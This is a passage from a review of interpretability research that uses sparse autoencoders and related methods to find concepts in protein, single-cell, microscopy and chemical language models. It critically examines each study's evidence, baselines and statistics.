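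Some apparent errors come from gaps in the database. One feature marks a single position in the Nudix box, a short protein motif. It fired strongly on a protein that SwissProt doesn't list as having the motif but InterPro, another database, does. The feature's measured precision was therefore slightly too low, though a few confirmed cases aren't enough to estimate how often this happens.

Across the layers, SwissProt concepts label less than 20% of the features. Simon and Zou therefore had Claude describe 1,200 features and predict how strongly each would activate on new proteins. The median correlation with the true values was 0.72. However, Claude was given each protein's database entry and predicted only the feature's highest activation in that protein. A description could therefore score well by naming the right protein family, even if it was wrong about which residues activate the feature.

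Simon and Zou also tested whether a few features affect ESM-2's predictions. Collagen-like proteins have a glycine at every third position, and three features activate on these repeating glycines. They strengthened these features at one glycine in a short sequence and hid the amino acid three positions later. ESM-2 then gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position. Strengthening features that detect glycine in general raised its probability only at the position where they were strengthened. This is clear evidence that the first three features encode the repeat, but the pattern is unusually simple to test.

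### Protein families and spread-out patterns

Adams and colleagues also trained SAEs on ESM-2 and found that the model combines generic features with features specific to one protein family. This distinction matters when naming features, because if every protein in a family binds zinc at the same site, a family-specific feature that activates there will look like a zinc detector. Researchers must test the feature on proteins from other families to tell whether it responds to zinc binding itself.

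The LessWrong post *Weird Features in Protein LLMs* describes a concept that may not correspond to any single feature. The post's "Gram lens" compares a protein model's activations at every pair of positions. In an alpha helix, where the chain coils like a spring, a pattern recurs every seven residues, or about two turns. The post suggests that the model represents a helix by this repeating pattern rather than by one direction. It also reports related features in InterProt, the feature viewer that Adams and colleagues built, but a user would have to find all of them to see the whole pattern. The post used a different model, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the post is right, "lies in a helix" could be easy to read from the activations even though every individual feature has a poor F1 for it.

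### Structure prediction and the unnamed ligand features

Programs that predict protein structures pose a further problem when they store numbers for every pair of positions. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* applies sparse autoencoders to ESM2-3B, the language model on which the structure predictor ESMFold is built. Like other ESM-2 models, ESM2-3B has one activation per residue. But Boltz-2, which predicts how proteins and small molecules fit together, also stores 128 numbers for each pair of positions. A complex with 300 positions has 90,000 pairs, so giving each pair its own features would produce far too many to inspect.

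Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, use singular value decomposition to summarise the pairs that each position belongs to in 128 numbers. They add these to the position's own 384 numbers and train an SAE with 16,384 features on the result. The same features have to rebuild both kinds of activation. For positions i and j, the pair's numbers are

ẑᵢⱼ = R hᵢ + C hⱼ + b

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the feature strengths at the two positions, R and C are decoder tables, and b is a learned offset.

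The sum keeps the number of features manageable but limits what they can express. Suppose residue 1 touches 2, and residue 3 touches 4, but 1 doesn't touch 4 and 3 doesn't touch 2. The formula always makes ẑ₁₂ + ẑ₃₄ equal ẑ₁₄ + ẑ₃₂, so it cannot give 1 for both contacts and 0 for both non-contacts. PairSAE's features can encode that a residue takes part in contacts, but not which residue it touches.

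The features matched many annotations from UniProt, the larger database that contains SwissProt. In the earlier of two layers, 29.1% of the tested concepts had a feature with an F1 of at least 0.5, measured position by position, compared with 24.0% in the later layer. Single neurons from the last layer of ESM-2 reached this standard for only 0.8% of concepts. But that comparison changes both the model and the method, so it can't show how much the SAE helped. Neurons from Boltz-2 would have been a better baseline.

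Migliorini and colleagues then asked which features are associated with Boltz-2's predictions of how tightly a small molecule, or ligand, binds to a protein. They used LASSO, a form of regression that sets most of its coefficients to zero. With 291 features from the later layer, the regression explained 53% of the variation in those predictions on a separate test set. Because it predicted Boltz-2's output rather than measured binding, the result is evidence about the model but not necessarily about chemistry.

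Most of the ten most influential features in each layer fired on the ligands. Migliorini and colleagues could not name these features because few annotations describe parts of ligands. One feature in the earlier layer fired on complexes with low predicted binding. In the examples the researchers show, Boltz-2 had placed the ligand away from the protein surface. The feature may therefore detect a failed prediction rather than a chemical property, which chemical annotations would not reveal.

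### Genomes and disputed labels

Migliorini and colleagues also list Evo 2, a foundation model for genomes, among the models in which researchers have used SAEs to find interpretable features. Catalogues of protein-coding genes disagree, so a feature that marked coding DNA perfectly according to one catalogue would appear inaccurate according to another.

### An atlas of single-cell features

Single-cell models learn from measurements of how active each gene is in individual cells. Geneformer takes as input a list of a cell's genes ranked by activity, while scGPT takes the activity levels themselves. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained an SAE on every layer of both models. The Geneformer analysis used 2,000 cells from K562, a leukaemia cell line, and an SAE with 4,608 features for each of the 18 layers. Of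 the 82,525 active Geneformer features, 43,241 (52.4%) had at least one significant match in a database. For scGPT, 7,595 of 24,527 active features (31.0%) had a match.

Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which each feature activates most strongly and tested whether they overlapped more than expected by chance with gene sets from five databases. These databases list biological processes, pathways, interacting proteins and the targets of transcription factors. He counted a feature as annotated if it had at least one significant overlap.

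A feature can pass this test with very few relevant genes. Suppose there are 10,000 genes and a pathway contains ten of them. A random list of 20 genes would include three or more from the pathway less than once in a million tries. Three shared genes would therefore be significant even after a strict correction for 50,000 gene sets. The feature would be named after the pathway even if the other 17 genes were unrelated to it.

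Chance doesn't explain the 52.4%, because a correctly run test would annotate at most about 5% of random lists. But passing the test shows only that some of the genes in a list belong together. Genes in the same pathway often rise and fall together, so clustering genes by their activity in the raw data might do as well. Kendiukhov reports no such baseline, nor one with shuffled weights like Simon and Zou's. The choice of background also matters, because if the test compared the 20 genes with the whole genome, even random lists of genes active in K562 would look enriched for basic cell processes.

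Kendiukhov also argues that Geneformer packs at least 82,525 concepts into 1,152 dimensions, a compression of more than 70 to 1. This count combines the dictionaries of all 18 layers, so it may include the same concept many times. Within one layer the ratio is 4 to 1, which he chose before training.

His finding that 99.8% of the features are "invisible to SVD" is also less surprising than it sounds. He counted a feature as visible if its cosine similarity with one of the top 50 singular vectors was above 0.7. A vector can be that close to at most two mutually perpendicular directions, and the features in a layer are nearly perpendicular to one another. Fifty vectors could therefore match only about 100 of 4,608 features, so roughly 98% would be invisible whatever the model had learned.

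To test whether the features affect Geneformer's output, he set 50 richly annotated features to zero, one at a time. The median feature changed the output 2.36 times as much for genes that fit its annotation as for other genes. This shows an effect on the output, but some of the specificity results from how the features were annotated. A feature gets its annotation from the genes on which it is active, so removing it will change the activations of those genes most.

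### The test for regulatory logic

Genes can be active together without one controlling the other, so Kendiukhov asked whether the features also encode which transcription factor regulates which genes. He used data from an experiment in which biologists had reduced the activity of one gene at a time in K562 cells. He chose 100 of these genes, including 48 transcription factors with known targets in the TRRUST database.

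For each of the 100, he ran 20 altered cells through Geneformer, encoded their layer-11 activations with the SAE, and recorded which features changed significantly compared with unaltered cells. For each transcription factor, he then tested whether the top genes of the changed features included more of its known targets than expected.

Reducing a gene's activity changed at least one feature in 92 of the 100 cases. But the changed features matched the known targets for only three of the 48 transcription factors, or 6.2%. Kendiukhov had set 30% as the threshold for success. He concludes that Geneformer detects a change in the cell's state but encodes little of the regulation behind it.

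However, the test had little chance of finding regulation. On average, only 2.54 features changed per gene, so the test looked for the known targets among about 50 top genes. TRRUST contains only a fraction of the true targets, as Kendiukhov acknowledges, and some listed targets may not respond in K562 cells. He could have checked for these problems by running the same test on the raw gene activity. If the known targets did not stand out there either, the result would be weak evidence about Geneformer.

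The 6.2% and the 52.4% are also not directly comparable, because a feature could be annotated by matching any of thousands of gene sets, whereas each transcription factor had to match its own list of targets. If each of the 48 tests had a 5% chance of a false positive, two or three would pass by chance, so even the three successes may not be real.

Kendiukhov repeated the test with an SAE trained on immune, kidney and lung cells as well as K562. Five transcription factors passed, none of them among the original three. He takes the small improvement as evidence that the limit lies in Geneformer and not in the SAE. But both tests used the same altered cells and list of targets, so any weakness in those would have affected both results. His conclusion is still plausible, because a model can learn to predict gene activity from genes that vary together without learning which one controls the others.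 The experiment gives no evidence that Geneformer has learned more than these correlations, but it doesn't rule that out.

### An immunologist's reading

Kendiukhov describes his work as the first systematic use of SAEs on single-cell foundation models. Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, had already trained SAEs on scGPT and a smaller model, scVI, using data from immune cells. Their features describe whole cells instead of individual genes, so the researchers needed a way to find which genes activate each feature.

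Their method starts with a cell in which the feature is strong and finds the most similar cells in which it is off. It then replaces the activity of one gene at a time with the value from a similar cell. The gene's score is the resulting drop in the feature:

score = (feature strength in the original cell) − (feature strength after the replacement)

A gene's score is the amount a feature weakens when that gene is replaced. For example, if replacing gene A lowers a feature's strength from 4 to 1, gene A scores 3. A gene whose replacement leaves the strength at 4 scores 0, even if it is usually very active in cells of this kind. The features weakened more when Claye and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring genes together than when they replaced the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups of cells. The method can miss genes that substitute for each other, since replacing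 either one alone may have no effect.

An immunologist then examined 20 features and 20 neurons from each model without knowing which were which. For each, the expert saw the highest-scoring genes with short descriptions of their functions, and could consult other sources. In both models, the features were easier to interpret than the neurons. But nearly half of the features had no interpretation from either the expert or an automated search for matching processes in the Gene Ontology.

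When the search and the immunologist both gave an answer, the immunologist's was sometimes more useful. The search labelled one scVI feature "positive regulation of immune response", which would fit much of the dataset. The immunologist suggested plasmacytoid dendritic cells, a specific type of immune cell, and noted that some of the genes didn't fit. Because the study used only one expert, we can't tell whether another would have chosen the same name.

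Claye and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers look for answers where existing knowledge makes them easy to see. The Gene Ontology assigned no biological process to 270 of the 1,200 genes given to scGPT, or to 5,113 of the 8,000 given to scVI. An automated search can't use those genes to name a feature, however strongly they activate it. An expert can look them up but may also find little about them.

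The features also preserved most of what scGPT's activations contained. A linear classifier identified the type of immune cell with 86% accuracy from the features and 87% from the neurons. For three phases of the cell cycle, accuracy was 49% from the features and 48% from the neurons. The SAE therefore made the information easier to inspect but did not make classification more accurate overall.

### Control images in microscopy

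*Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning* applies concept discovery to a model trained on microscope images of stained cells. Many of the images show cells in which researchers had disabled a gene, but the model learned only to fill in hidden parts of the images, without labels. Its activations vary most with properties that also differ between healthy cells, such as their stage in the cell cycle, so a method designed to reconstruct the activations will use much of its dictionary to represent those properties.

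The study reduces this problem by using images of untreated cells as controls. It rescales the activations so that the controls vary equally in every direction. Suppose the controls have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another, and disabling a gene shifts the activation by 5 along the first and 3 along the second. After rescaling, the shifts are 0.5 and 3. The second shift now matters more to the reconstruction because a shift that large is unusual among untreated cells.

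The researchers call this weak supervision because a user has to know which cells are untreated but not what the treatment does. The method is therefore attractive for concepts that nobody can define. But it also suppresses real effects that resemble normal variation. For example, if disabling a gene mainly changes how long cells spend in each stage of their cycle, the rescaling will make that effect harder to find.

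The study also replaces the SAE's encoder with a step-by-step search, which selects the five dictionary directions that best fit an activation, subtracts their contribution and repeats this on what remains, up to 20 times. Only 341 of the 8,192 features went unused, compared with 8,026 for a TopK SAE. The new features also distinguished cell types and treatments better, but the TopK SAE had only 166 features in regular use, so a better-trained one might have been more competitive.

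Some features responded to cell types or to the effects of disabling particular genes. Others responded to light leaks, dead cells or the experimental batch. More than 100 features had a selectivity of at least 0.1 for groups of genes with related functions. Selectivity is the share of a group's images on which a feature fires minus the share of other images on which it fires. A feature that fires on 15% of the group's images and 5% of the rest would qualify, although it would miss most of the group.

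An expert helped to check one feature linked to genes that hold neighbouring cells together. The expert judged 31 of 124 cells in five images to be unaffected by the loss of these genes. For 27 of the 31, the cell's region of the image matched the feature poorly, as expected. The feature could therefore separate affected from unaffected cells within one image, although nobody had labelled individual cells for training.

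To measure what the dictionary loses, the researchers trained linear classifiers on the original activations and on the reconstructions. The reconstructions kept almost all the information about cell type and about five genes whose loss has strong effects. But classifiers trained on the reconstructions were clearly less accurate than those trained on the original activations at distinguishing 1,138 gene-silencing treatments or 39 groups of related genes, tasks that often involve subtle changes in cell shape. Even with the original activations, a classifier identified the right gene group only 32.1% of the time, compared with about 2.6% for guessing.

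The researchers suggest that the cause could be the discovery method, the size of the model, or a lack of linear directions for subtle changes. The last two seem less likely to explain the drop in accuracy, because a linear classifier could read the missing information from the model's original activations but the dictionary failed to preserve it.

### Rich labels and visible success

| Study | Labels or judge | Result |
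|---|---|---|
| Simon and Zou, ESM-2 | SwissProt | 25% of features in the best layer have an F1 above 0.5 |
| Migliorini and colleagues, Boltz-2 | mainly UniProt | 29.1% of concepts have a feature with an F1 of at least 0.5 |
| Kendiukhov, Geneformer | five gene databases | 52.4% of features overlap with at least one gene set |
| Claye and colleagues, scGPT and scVI | one immunologist; Gene Ontology | nearly half of features remain uninterpreted |
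| *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning*, cell images | groups of related genes | more than 100 of 8,192 features have a selectivity of at least 0.1 |

The highest percentage in the table comes from one of the easiest tests. The protein results are stronger evidence because a feature has to activate on the right residues and mostly stay inactive elsewhere. Proteins also have the most detailed labels, which make good features easiest to recognise. Discovery would therefore appear to work best for proteins, as it does here, even if SAEs worked equally well on all these models.

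PairSAE offers some evidence that labels account for part of the difference, because it uses a single dictionary for both proteins and ligands. Its protein features matched many annotations. Its ligand features had no names, but most of the features that best predicted Boltz-2's binding estimates were ligand features. These ligand features therefore carry information about the model's output, even if some of it concerns failed predictions rather than chemistry.

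Researchers could measure the effect of labels by deleting SwissProt annotations at random and counting how many ESM-2 features still matched a concept. The features would not change, so any fall in the count would come from the labels. But better labels would not restore the lost information about subtle cell shapes, because it is missing from the reconstruction.

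## Discovered features in models of molecules

Chemistry has no counterpart to SwissProt, so researchers who study chemical models have to assemble their own list of candidate concepts before checking features against it.

### Atoms, fragments and whole molecules

They write most of these candidates in SMARTS, a search language based on SMILES. For instance, the pattern C(=O)N matches the core of an amide, a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen and also bonded to a nitrogen. In *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026) sort such patterns into single atoms (any chlorine), atoms in a particular setting (the nitrogen of a nitro group) and whole substructures (all three nitrogens of an azide). They took 533 patterns for common functional groups from RDKit and expanded them to 2,473 by adding a separate pattern for each atom. They generated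 another 2,483 from the atoms and neighbours that occur in their data.

Other concepts describe the whole molecule rather than a particular part of it, such as molecular weight and polar surface area (the part of the surface that belongs to polar atoms). Researchers match features to these concepts by correlation. "Binds opioid receptors" is even harder to match because no formula defines it, so someone has to measure it.

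A lower-case c in SMARTS matches a carbon that the toolkit labels aromatic, so even the pattern library relies on one of the disputed definitions of aromaticity.

### Early work on graph networks

Many chemical models represent a molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Each layer computes an atom's activation from the previous activations of that atom and its neighbours. A neuron therefore has a value at every atom, and researchers can compare that value with the atom's properties.

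In 2023, Xuanyuan and colleagues matched single neurons to logical combinations of simple properties. Such a search starts with statements like "is a nitrogen" and "has an oxygen neighbour", joins them with *and*, *or* and *not*, and keeps the combinations that best fit the atoms the neuron fires on. Suppose a neuron fires on 10 atoms, "is a nitrogen with two oxygen neighbours" is true of 12, and 8 atoms are in both groups. The overlap is 8 / (10 + 12 − 8) = 0.57. A chemist would recognise this combination as describing the nitrogen of a nitro group, although nobody had listed nitro groups in advance. But the search can only combine the statements it starts with, and no statement about an atom's immediate neighbours can express that a ring holds six π electrons.

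Clustering needs no starting statements. Magister and colleagues introduced it for graph networks in 2021 with GCExplainer, which clusters activations for a person to interpret. In a network that predicts mutations, nitro nitrogens might form one cluster and ring carbons another. K-means assigns each atom to only one cluster, so a ring carbon attached to a nitro group raises the same problem as the molecule with both a ring and a chlorine.

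Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) judged in *Automated Molecular Concept Generation and Labeling with Large Language Models* that the clustering and neuron methods often handle the complexity of molecular structures poorly. By late 2025, researchers had begun to apply SAEs to chemical language models, which take SMILES strings as input instead of graphs.

### SMI-TED: one vector for the whole molecule

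SMI-TED, a foundation model with 289 million parameters, learned to compress a SMILES string into 768 numbers and rebuild the string from them. In December 2025, Cohen and colleagues trained an SAE on these vectors for five million molecules from PubChem, a public database. The SAE has 6,144 features, of which 80 are active for each molecule. Since each molecule has only one vector, a feature can indicate that a nitrate group is present but not where it is.

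They first checked how well the best single feature and the best single neuron detect each of 14 functional groups. The table gives the F1 scores for five of the groups. The last column gives the F1 score of a detector that fires on every molecule, which is 2p / (1 + p) for a group found in a fraction p of the molecules.

| Group | Share of molecules | Best feature | Best neuron | Fires on everything |
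|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alkyl carbon | 88.3% | 0.945 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Carbonyl | 51.2% | 0.745 | 0.735 | 0.677 |
| Hydroxyl | 39.6% | 0.838 | 0.654 | 0.567 |
| Thiol | 1.0% | 0.900 | 0.135 | 0.019 |
| Nitrate | 0.1% | 1.000 | 0.056 | 0.002 |

The high scores for alkyl carbon mean almost nothing. The rare groups are much better evidence, because a feature isolates them and no single neuron does. The exact scores are probably too high, though, because each is the best result from thousands of features and five test folds. Cyanamide and peroxide groups both scored 0.667, the score for one correct hit and one error, so some folds may contain only a handful of the relevant molecules.

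SMI-TED can turn a vector back into a molecule, so Cohen and colleagues could also switch a feature off and inspect the result. When they switched off the carbonyl feature in one molecule, the core remained but a pentyl chain replaced the carbonyl group. Switching off 749 of the 2,501 active features produced a different valid molecule, whereas changing single neurons never did. That comparison is uneven because removing a feature changes many neurons at once. Shifting the vector equally far in a random direction would be a better control.

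For whole-molecule properties, they compared the features with 1,613 standard descriptors. The average descriptor correlated at 0.3 or higher with about 6 features, compared with 66 neurons, so the SAE concentrates the information in fewer units. Some of these descriptors are fairly local, though. The strongest match, with a correlation of 0.89, was with a sum over carbons that have a triple bond, which is close to a substructure detector.

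The toxicity results are weaker evidence than they seem for Cohen and colleagues' conclusion that the SAE isolates the toxic signal in a compact set of features. Classifiers that predicted damage to mitochondria did about equally well with all 768 neurons and with all 6,144 features (areas under the precision–recall curve of 0.603 and 0.606), but 213 neurons and only 19 features were significant predictors at p < 0.05. Even if all 6,144 features were unrelated to toxicity, about 307 should pass that threshold by chance. Finding only 19 suggests that the test was unreliable, which is unsurprising because the dataset had only 3,742 molecules, fewer than the number of features. The score of 0.606 also belongs to the classifier with all the features, so it doesn't show that the 19 would be enough.

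The most intriguing feature fires strongly on just three compounds, all of which act on the three main opioid receptors. Two are close relatives, but the third is no more similar to them than a random molecule might be. The largest structure all three share also occurs in 247 other molecules, so it cannot explain the feature by itself. If the feature represents opioid activity, the network has grouped molecules by what they do in the body, although it was trained only on their structures.

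Three molecules are too few to establish that. Cohen and colleagues found the feature by searching the whole dictionary for the one whose molecules shared the most biological targets, which will turn up some coincidences. The search also favours opioids, because chemists often test them on all three receptors. The same feature number, 2201, appears among the three leading predictors of mitochondrial toxicity, so the feature may respond to something broader. A pharmacologist could collect other known opioids and check whether the feature fires on them more often than on similar molecules with no opioid activity.

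### MolFormer: chemistry and spelling

A toolkit can write the same molecule as several SMILES strings, depending on which atom it starts from. Ethanol, for example, can be CCO or OCC. The toolkit's rules select one of these as the canonical string, and many chemical language models train only on canonical strings. A feature in such a model may therefore represent something about the molecule or about how the toolkit writes it.

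Kenneth and colleagues looked for both kinds in MolFormer, which computes a separate activation for each symbol in the string. They trained SAEs with 3,072 features on five of its layers and sorted the features by the symbols they fired on. Features for ring digits, parentheses, bond symbols and the dots between separate fragments were the least common in every layer. Nearly half of the features up to layer 9 fired mainly on atoms. In the last layer, features that fired on a mixture of symbols had become about as common as those for atoms.

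These proportions understate the influence of notation, because a feature can fire on atoms for reasons that have nothing to do with chemistry. One feature in layer 1 counts as an atom feature because it fires on the letter C, but it fires more strongly the later the C comes in the string. Features that track position in this way were common in early layers and rarer in later ones. Other features fire on everything except one kind of symbol, such as carbon, and Kenneth and colleagues suspect these could be an artefact of the small dictionary.

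Among the features that matched a SMARTS pattern, those in the early layers mostly detected single atoms, while layers 6 and 9 had more that detected atoms in a particular setting. The network appeared to represent amides and carboxylic acids with a shared feature for C=O, together with one for C–N in amides or C–O in acids, rather than with a separate feature for each group. The concept "amide" would then be represented by a combination of features, much like the logical formulas for neurons in graph networks, and a search for a single amide feature could miss it.

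Whole substructures showed no clear trend across the layers, but the scoring was strict. A feature counted as detecting a substructure only if it fired on every atom in it, whereas Simon and Zou counted a protein domain as detected if a feature fired anywhere inside it. A feature that fires only on the nitrogen in each nitro group would not count as detecting nitro groups, although it would match the pattern for that nitrogen.

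The clearest evidence about spelling comes from rewriting the strings. Kenneth and colleagues compared about 100,000 pairs of canonical and non-canonical strings for the same molecules, and about 300,000 pairs in which they had corrupted a valid string so that it no longer described a possible molecule. The features changed more between two spellings of the same molecule than between a valid string and its corrupted version. If the network mainly represented molecules, the corruption should have changed the features more.

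Position features caused much of the difference in other features between the two spellings. When Kenneth and colleagues set the position features in layers 1, 3 and 6 to their values for the canonical string, almost none of the other features in layers 9 and 12 still differed strongly. But MolFormer was trained only on canonical strings, so the experiment also measures its response to unfamiliar input. Training on varied spellings might reduce these differences.

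MolFormer's features still contain useful chemical information. A linear model using them gave the best result on 16 of 21 tasks about how the body handles a drug, although many margins were small. For mutagenicity, the feature with the most weight responds to nitrogens bonded to other nitrogens, and the next two respond to nitro groups and azides. All three patterns occur in known mutagens. The first is almost the concept missing from the list in Solà's pyrazole example. The SAE found this pattern without examples, but a person recognised it only because chemists already had a name for it.

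However, the top three features are only part of the explanation. Removing them barely affected the predictions, and performance fell significantly only when Kenneth and colleagues removed 512 or more features. For one liver enzyme, they could interpret just one of the top three in pharmacological terms.

### Circuits for rings, branches and bonds

*Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (Varadi, Marosi and Antal, 2025) studies how a small network writes SMILES one symbol at a time. To close a ring, the network has to repeat the digit that opened it, perhaps 20 symbols earlier. The paper looks for the attention heads responsible for this. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that pass information between positions in the string.

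A head's attention to the correct opening digit can be a poor guide to its importance. One head gives that digit 31% of its attention, which suggests that it finds the digit, but removing it lowered the share of valid molecules only from nearly 100% to 80%. Another head gives the digit just 3% of its attention, but removing it lowered the share to 25%. Handling parentheses seems to depend largely on a single head. Removing it left 64% of molecules valid, whereas removing random heads left 90%.

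Besides these grammar circuits, the network also has a representation of valence, the number of bonds an atom can still form. A linear classifier could read this number from layer 3 with 99% accuracy. Moving the activation along the classifier's direction made double and triple bonds more likely, as expected, but the effect was small. Even the largest shift raised the odds of a triple bond over a single one by only about 5%. Valence is also an easy case for a classifier, since software can calculate it for every atom.

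Varadi and colleagues also trained SAEs on the network and compared their features with 31 molecular fragments. Their score is

score = [(mean activation on the fragment − mean activation elsewhere) / standard deviation] × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of the string that belongs to the fragment. This amounts to the correlation between the feature and the fragment within a molecule, so a perfect detector would score 1. The SAE had the best detector for 25 of the 31 fragments, but its scores were modest: 0.46 for chlorine on an aromatic ring, 0.24 for benzene and 0.17 for furan.

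For amides, ketones and isopropyl groups, random directions score much higher than the SAE (0.49 against 0.22 for amides), though there is no reason to expect a random direction to represent amides. These fragments often come at the beginning of a canonical string (isopropyl as CC(C), for example), so the high scores may reflect something unusual about the first few activations. If so, a direction can score highly by tracking position in the string rather than chemistry, and the SAE's results need to be checked for this too.

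Rewriting the strings changed the features here too, especially in later layers. In the last layer, the sets of active features for two spellings of the same molecule had an overlap of 0.60 when the dictionary was smallest and 0.22 when it was largest. Many of the finer distinctions that a larger dictionary can represent seem, in this network, to concern the order of the symbols.

Chemists have long described molecules by fingerprints, which record which small substructures from a fixed list are present. In tests on 30 drug targets, predictions from the SAE features had an average error of 0.730, compared with 0.689 for fingerprints and 1.057 for the network's original activations. The features beat fingerprints on some other tasks, such as predicting toxicity to the heart, so they may add something to fingerprints even though they do not replace them.

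*A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (Balaji, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2026) compares models with between 0.5 million and 1 billion parameters. The models learned early the grammar of the strings that encode molecules. Chemical properties became readable from the networks more slowly, and larger models made them easier to read. But beyond about 5 million parameters, the models got little better at designing molecules to specification, so chemistry that a researcher can read from a network doesn't necessarily help the network with its task. SAE features also improved with model size, as measured by each feature's strongest correlation with a known property, but this measure would count a feature for an unknown concept as a failure.

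### Asking a language model for the list

A chemist could ask a general language model to suggest concepts instead of searching a network for them. Zhang and colleagues automated this in AutoMolCo. Given a task such as predicting solubility, GPT-3.5 proposes properties that might matter. The program then labels every molecule with a value for each property by prompting the language model for it, having GPT-4 write code to calculate it, or having GPT-4 write a call to RDKit. A simple model makes predictions from these labels, and the language model replaces the least useful concepts over three rounds.

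AutoMolCo builds a new model rather than explaining an existing one. It predicted two measures of how molecules interact with water slightly better than two graph networks did. It was slightly worse than both at predicting whether molecules enter the brain, and between the two at predicting whether molecules block an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease. The paper's abstract credits "simple linear models", but the best results for water came from small neural networks. On the smaller water dataset, the linear models in the paper's tables had errors of at least 2.5, compared with about 2.2 for the graph networks.

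The labels varied in quality. When GPT-3.5 estimated values directly from SMILES, 82% of the concepts that could be checked in the smallest dataset had a correlation of at least 0.7 with the true values, but only 22% did in the enzyme dataset. It gave melting points in a mixture of Celsius, Fahrenheit and kelvin. It also proposed acidity as a concept for molecules that are not acids, and Zhang and colleagues replaced the missing values with 100, far above the normal scale.

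AutoMolCo's concepts are standard. For solubility-related tasks, they include molecular weight, polar surface area, the number of hydrogen-bond donors and logP, which measures how a molecule divides between oil and water. GPT-4 could find an RDKit function for most of the proposed concepts, so somebody had already defined and programmed them. Experts found the final concepts consistent with existing knowledge, which Zhang and colleagues count in AutoMolCo's favour. That is a reasonable test of whether the concepts are sensible, but it would be hard for an unfamiliar concept to pass.

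AutoMolCo therefore saves a chemist from compiling a list of properties herself, and may include one she had forgotten. Its results don't show that it can extend the list beyond textbook chemistry. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, and a newer one might propose less obvious combinations. A researcher could test this by removing every proposal that RDKit can already calculate and measuring how much the rest improve the predictions.

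Automatic labelling can also hide disagreement about how to define a concept. One of AutoMolCo's concepts is the number of aromatic rings. RDKit would count them by its own rules, code generated by GPT-4 would use whatever rule was written into it, and GPT-3.5 would produce a count by a process nobody could inspect. Zhang and colleagues treat labels from external tools as always correct. This is true for molecular weight, but the number of aromatic rings in 2-pyridone depends on the definition of aromaticity, and RDKit's label reflects only the definition it implements.

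### Aromaticity or lower-case letters

Several of these networks have features that seem to respond to aromaticity. One MolFormer feature fires on aromatic carbons and raises the molecule's predicted tendency to dissolve in oil rather than water, which makes chemical sense. Varadi and colleagues found a feature that responds to fluorine attached to an aromatic carbon and much less to other fluorines. Cohen and colleagues tested 14 groups, none of them aromatic, but one of their features had a correlation of 0.85 with a descriptor that sums the surface area of certain atoms. In RDKit's table of atom types, those atoms include aromatic carbons bonded to hydrogen.

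These tests don't show that a network has learned the chemical idea. The researchers check the features with patterns or descriptors from the same kind of software that writes aromatic atoms in lower case, so a feature that only distinguished c from C would pass them all.

Kenneth and colleagues come closest to separating the two. Some of their corrupted strings contain rings with the wrong number of π electrons. For example, they replaced the oxygen in furan with a carbon, leaving a ring of five lower-case carbons with five π electrons, a number that Hückel's rule excludes. These errors changed the features less than most others did. Kenneth and colleagues infer that the SAE detects whether an atom belongs to an aromatic ring but is insensitive to its element.

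A response to lower-case letters would explain the result at least as well. The altered ring is no longer chemically aromatic, but its atoms are still written in lower case, and the features hardly changed. The comparison also can't settle the matter, because it used each feature's highest value anywhere in the string. A feature that fired on a second, intact ring would have looked the same after the change.

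A chemist could test an "aromatic" feature by writing benzene as C1=CC=CC=C1, with capital letters and alternating double bonds. If the feature still fired, it would have to depend on more than lowercase letters. If it didn't, the reason might only be that this spelling was rare in the training data. Training a network entirely on strings of this kind would remove that doubt, because any feature that picked out aromatic rings would then have to come from the pattern of atoms and bonds.

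Even that feature might represent only "ring with alternating double bonds". To connect it with the chemists' dispute, a researcher would need to compare its strength with measured ring currents and stabilisation energies across many rings, including the pyridones on which the toolkits disagree. If its strength followed only one of these criteria where the two conflict, the network would have learned a more specific concept than "aromatic".

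## Checking whether discovered concepts are real

An "aromatic" feature could still mislead a chemist even if it responds to benzene in either spelling and tracks ring currents. It might be only one of several equally good descriptions of the same layer, a random dictionary might have produced the same match, or the network might store the information but never use it. Each possibility needs a separate check, because a feature can pass one and fail the others.

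### Many factorisations fit equally well

Methods that factorise a layer approximate the table of activations A by UWᵀ, where U holds the amount of each concept in each input and W holds the concept vectors. For any square matrix R with an inverse R⁻¹,

UWᵀ = (UR)(R⁻¹Wᵀ)

because R and R⁻¹ cancel. The amounts in UR and the concept vectors in R⁻¹Wᵀ therefore rebuild the activations exactly as well as the originals do, and there are infinitely many choices of R.

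For example, three molecules contain a ring, a chlorine atom or both. If R has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the new concept vectors are half the sum and half the difference of the old ones.

| Molecule | Activation | From ring and chlorine | From the new vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) + (1, 0, −1) |
| Chlorine | (0, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 1) − (1, 0, −1) |
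| Both | (2, 2, 2) | (2, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 2) | 2 × (1, 1, 1) |

The new vectors point in the same two directions that singular value decomposition found and differ only in length. Non-negative factorisation excludes them because representing the chlorine molecule would require a negative amount of the second vector. Both pairs fit the data perfectly, so whether "contains a ring" counts as a concept depends on the method's constraint.

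### Conditions for a unique answer

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, determine when a constraint is enough to recover the true concepts. They assume that a fixed set of components, such as the colour and position of an object, generated each image, and that the layer stores each component along a direction. The components are identifiable if every solution that meets the method's criterion recovers them, apart from their order and scale. They apply two classical results to this setting and prove two new ones.

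| Method | What the components must be like | How the layer must store them |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | uncorrelated, with different variances | along perpendicular directions |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | independent, at most one with a bell-curve distribution | along any distinct directions |
| Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) | each changes its own pixels | along any distinct directions |
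| Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) | their effects on the pixels are perpendicular and vary in relative size | along any distinct directions |

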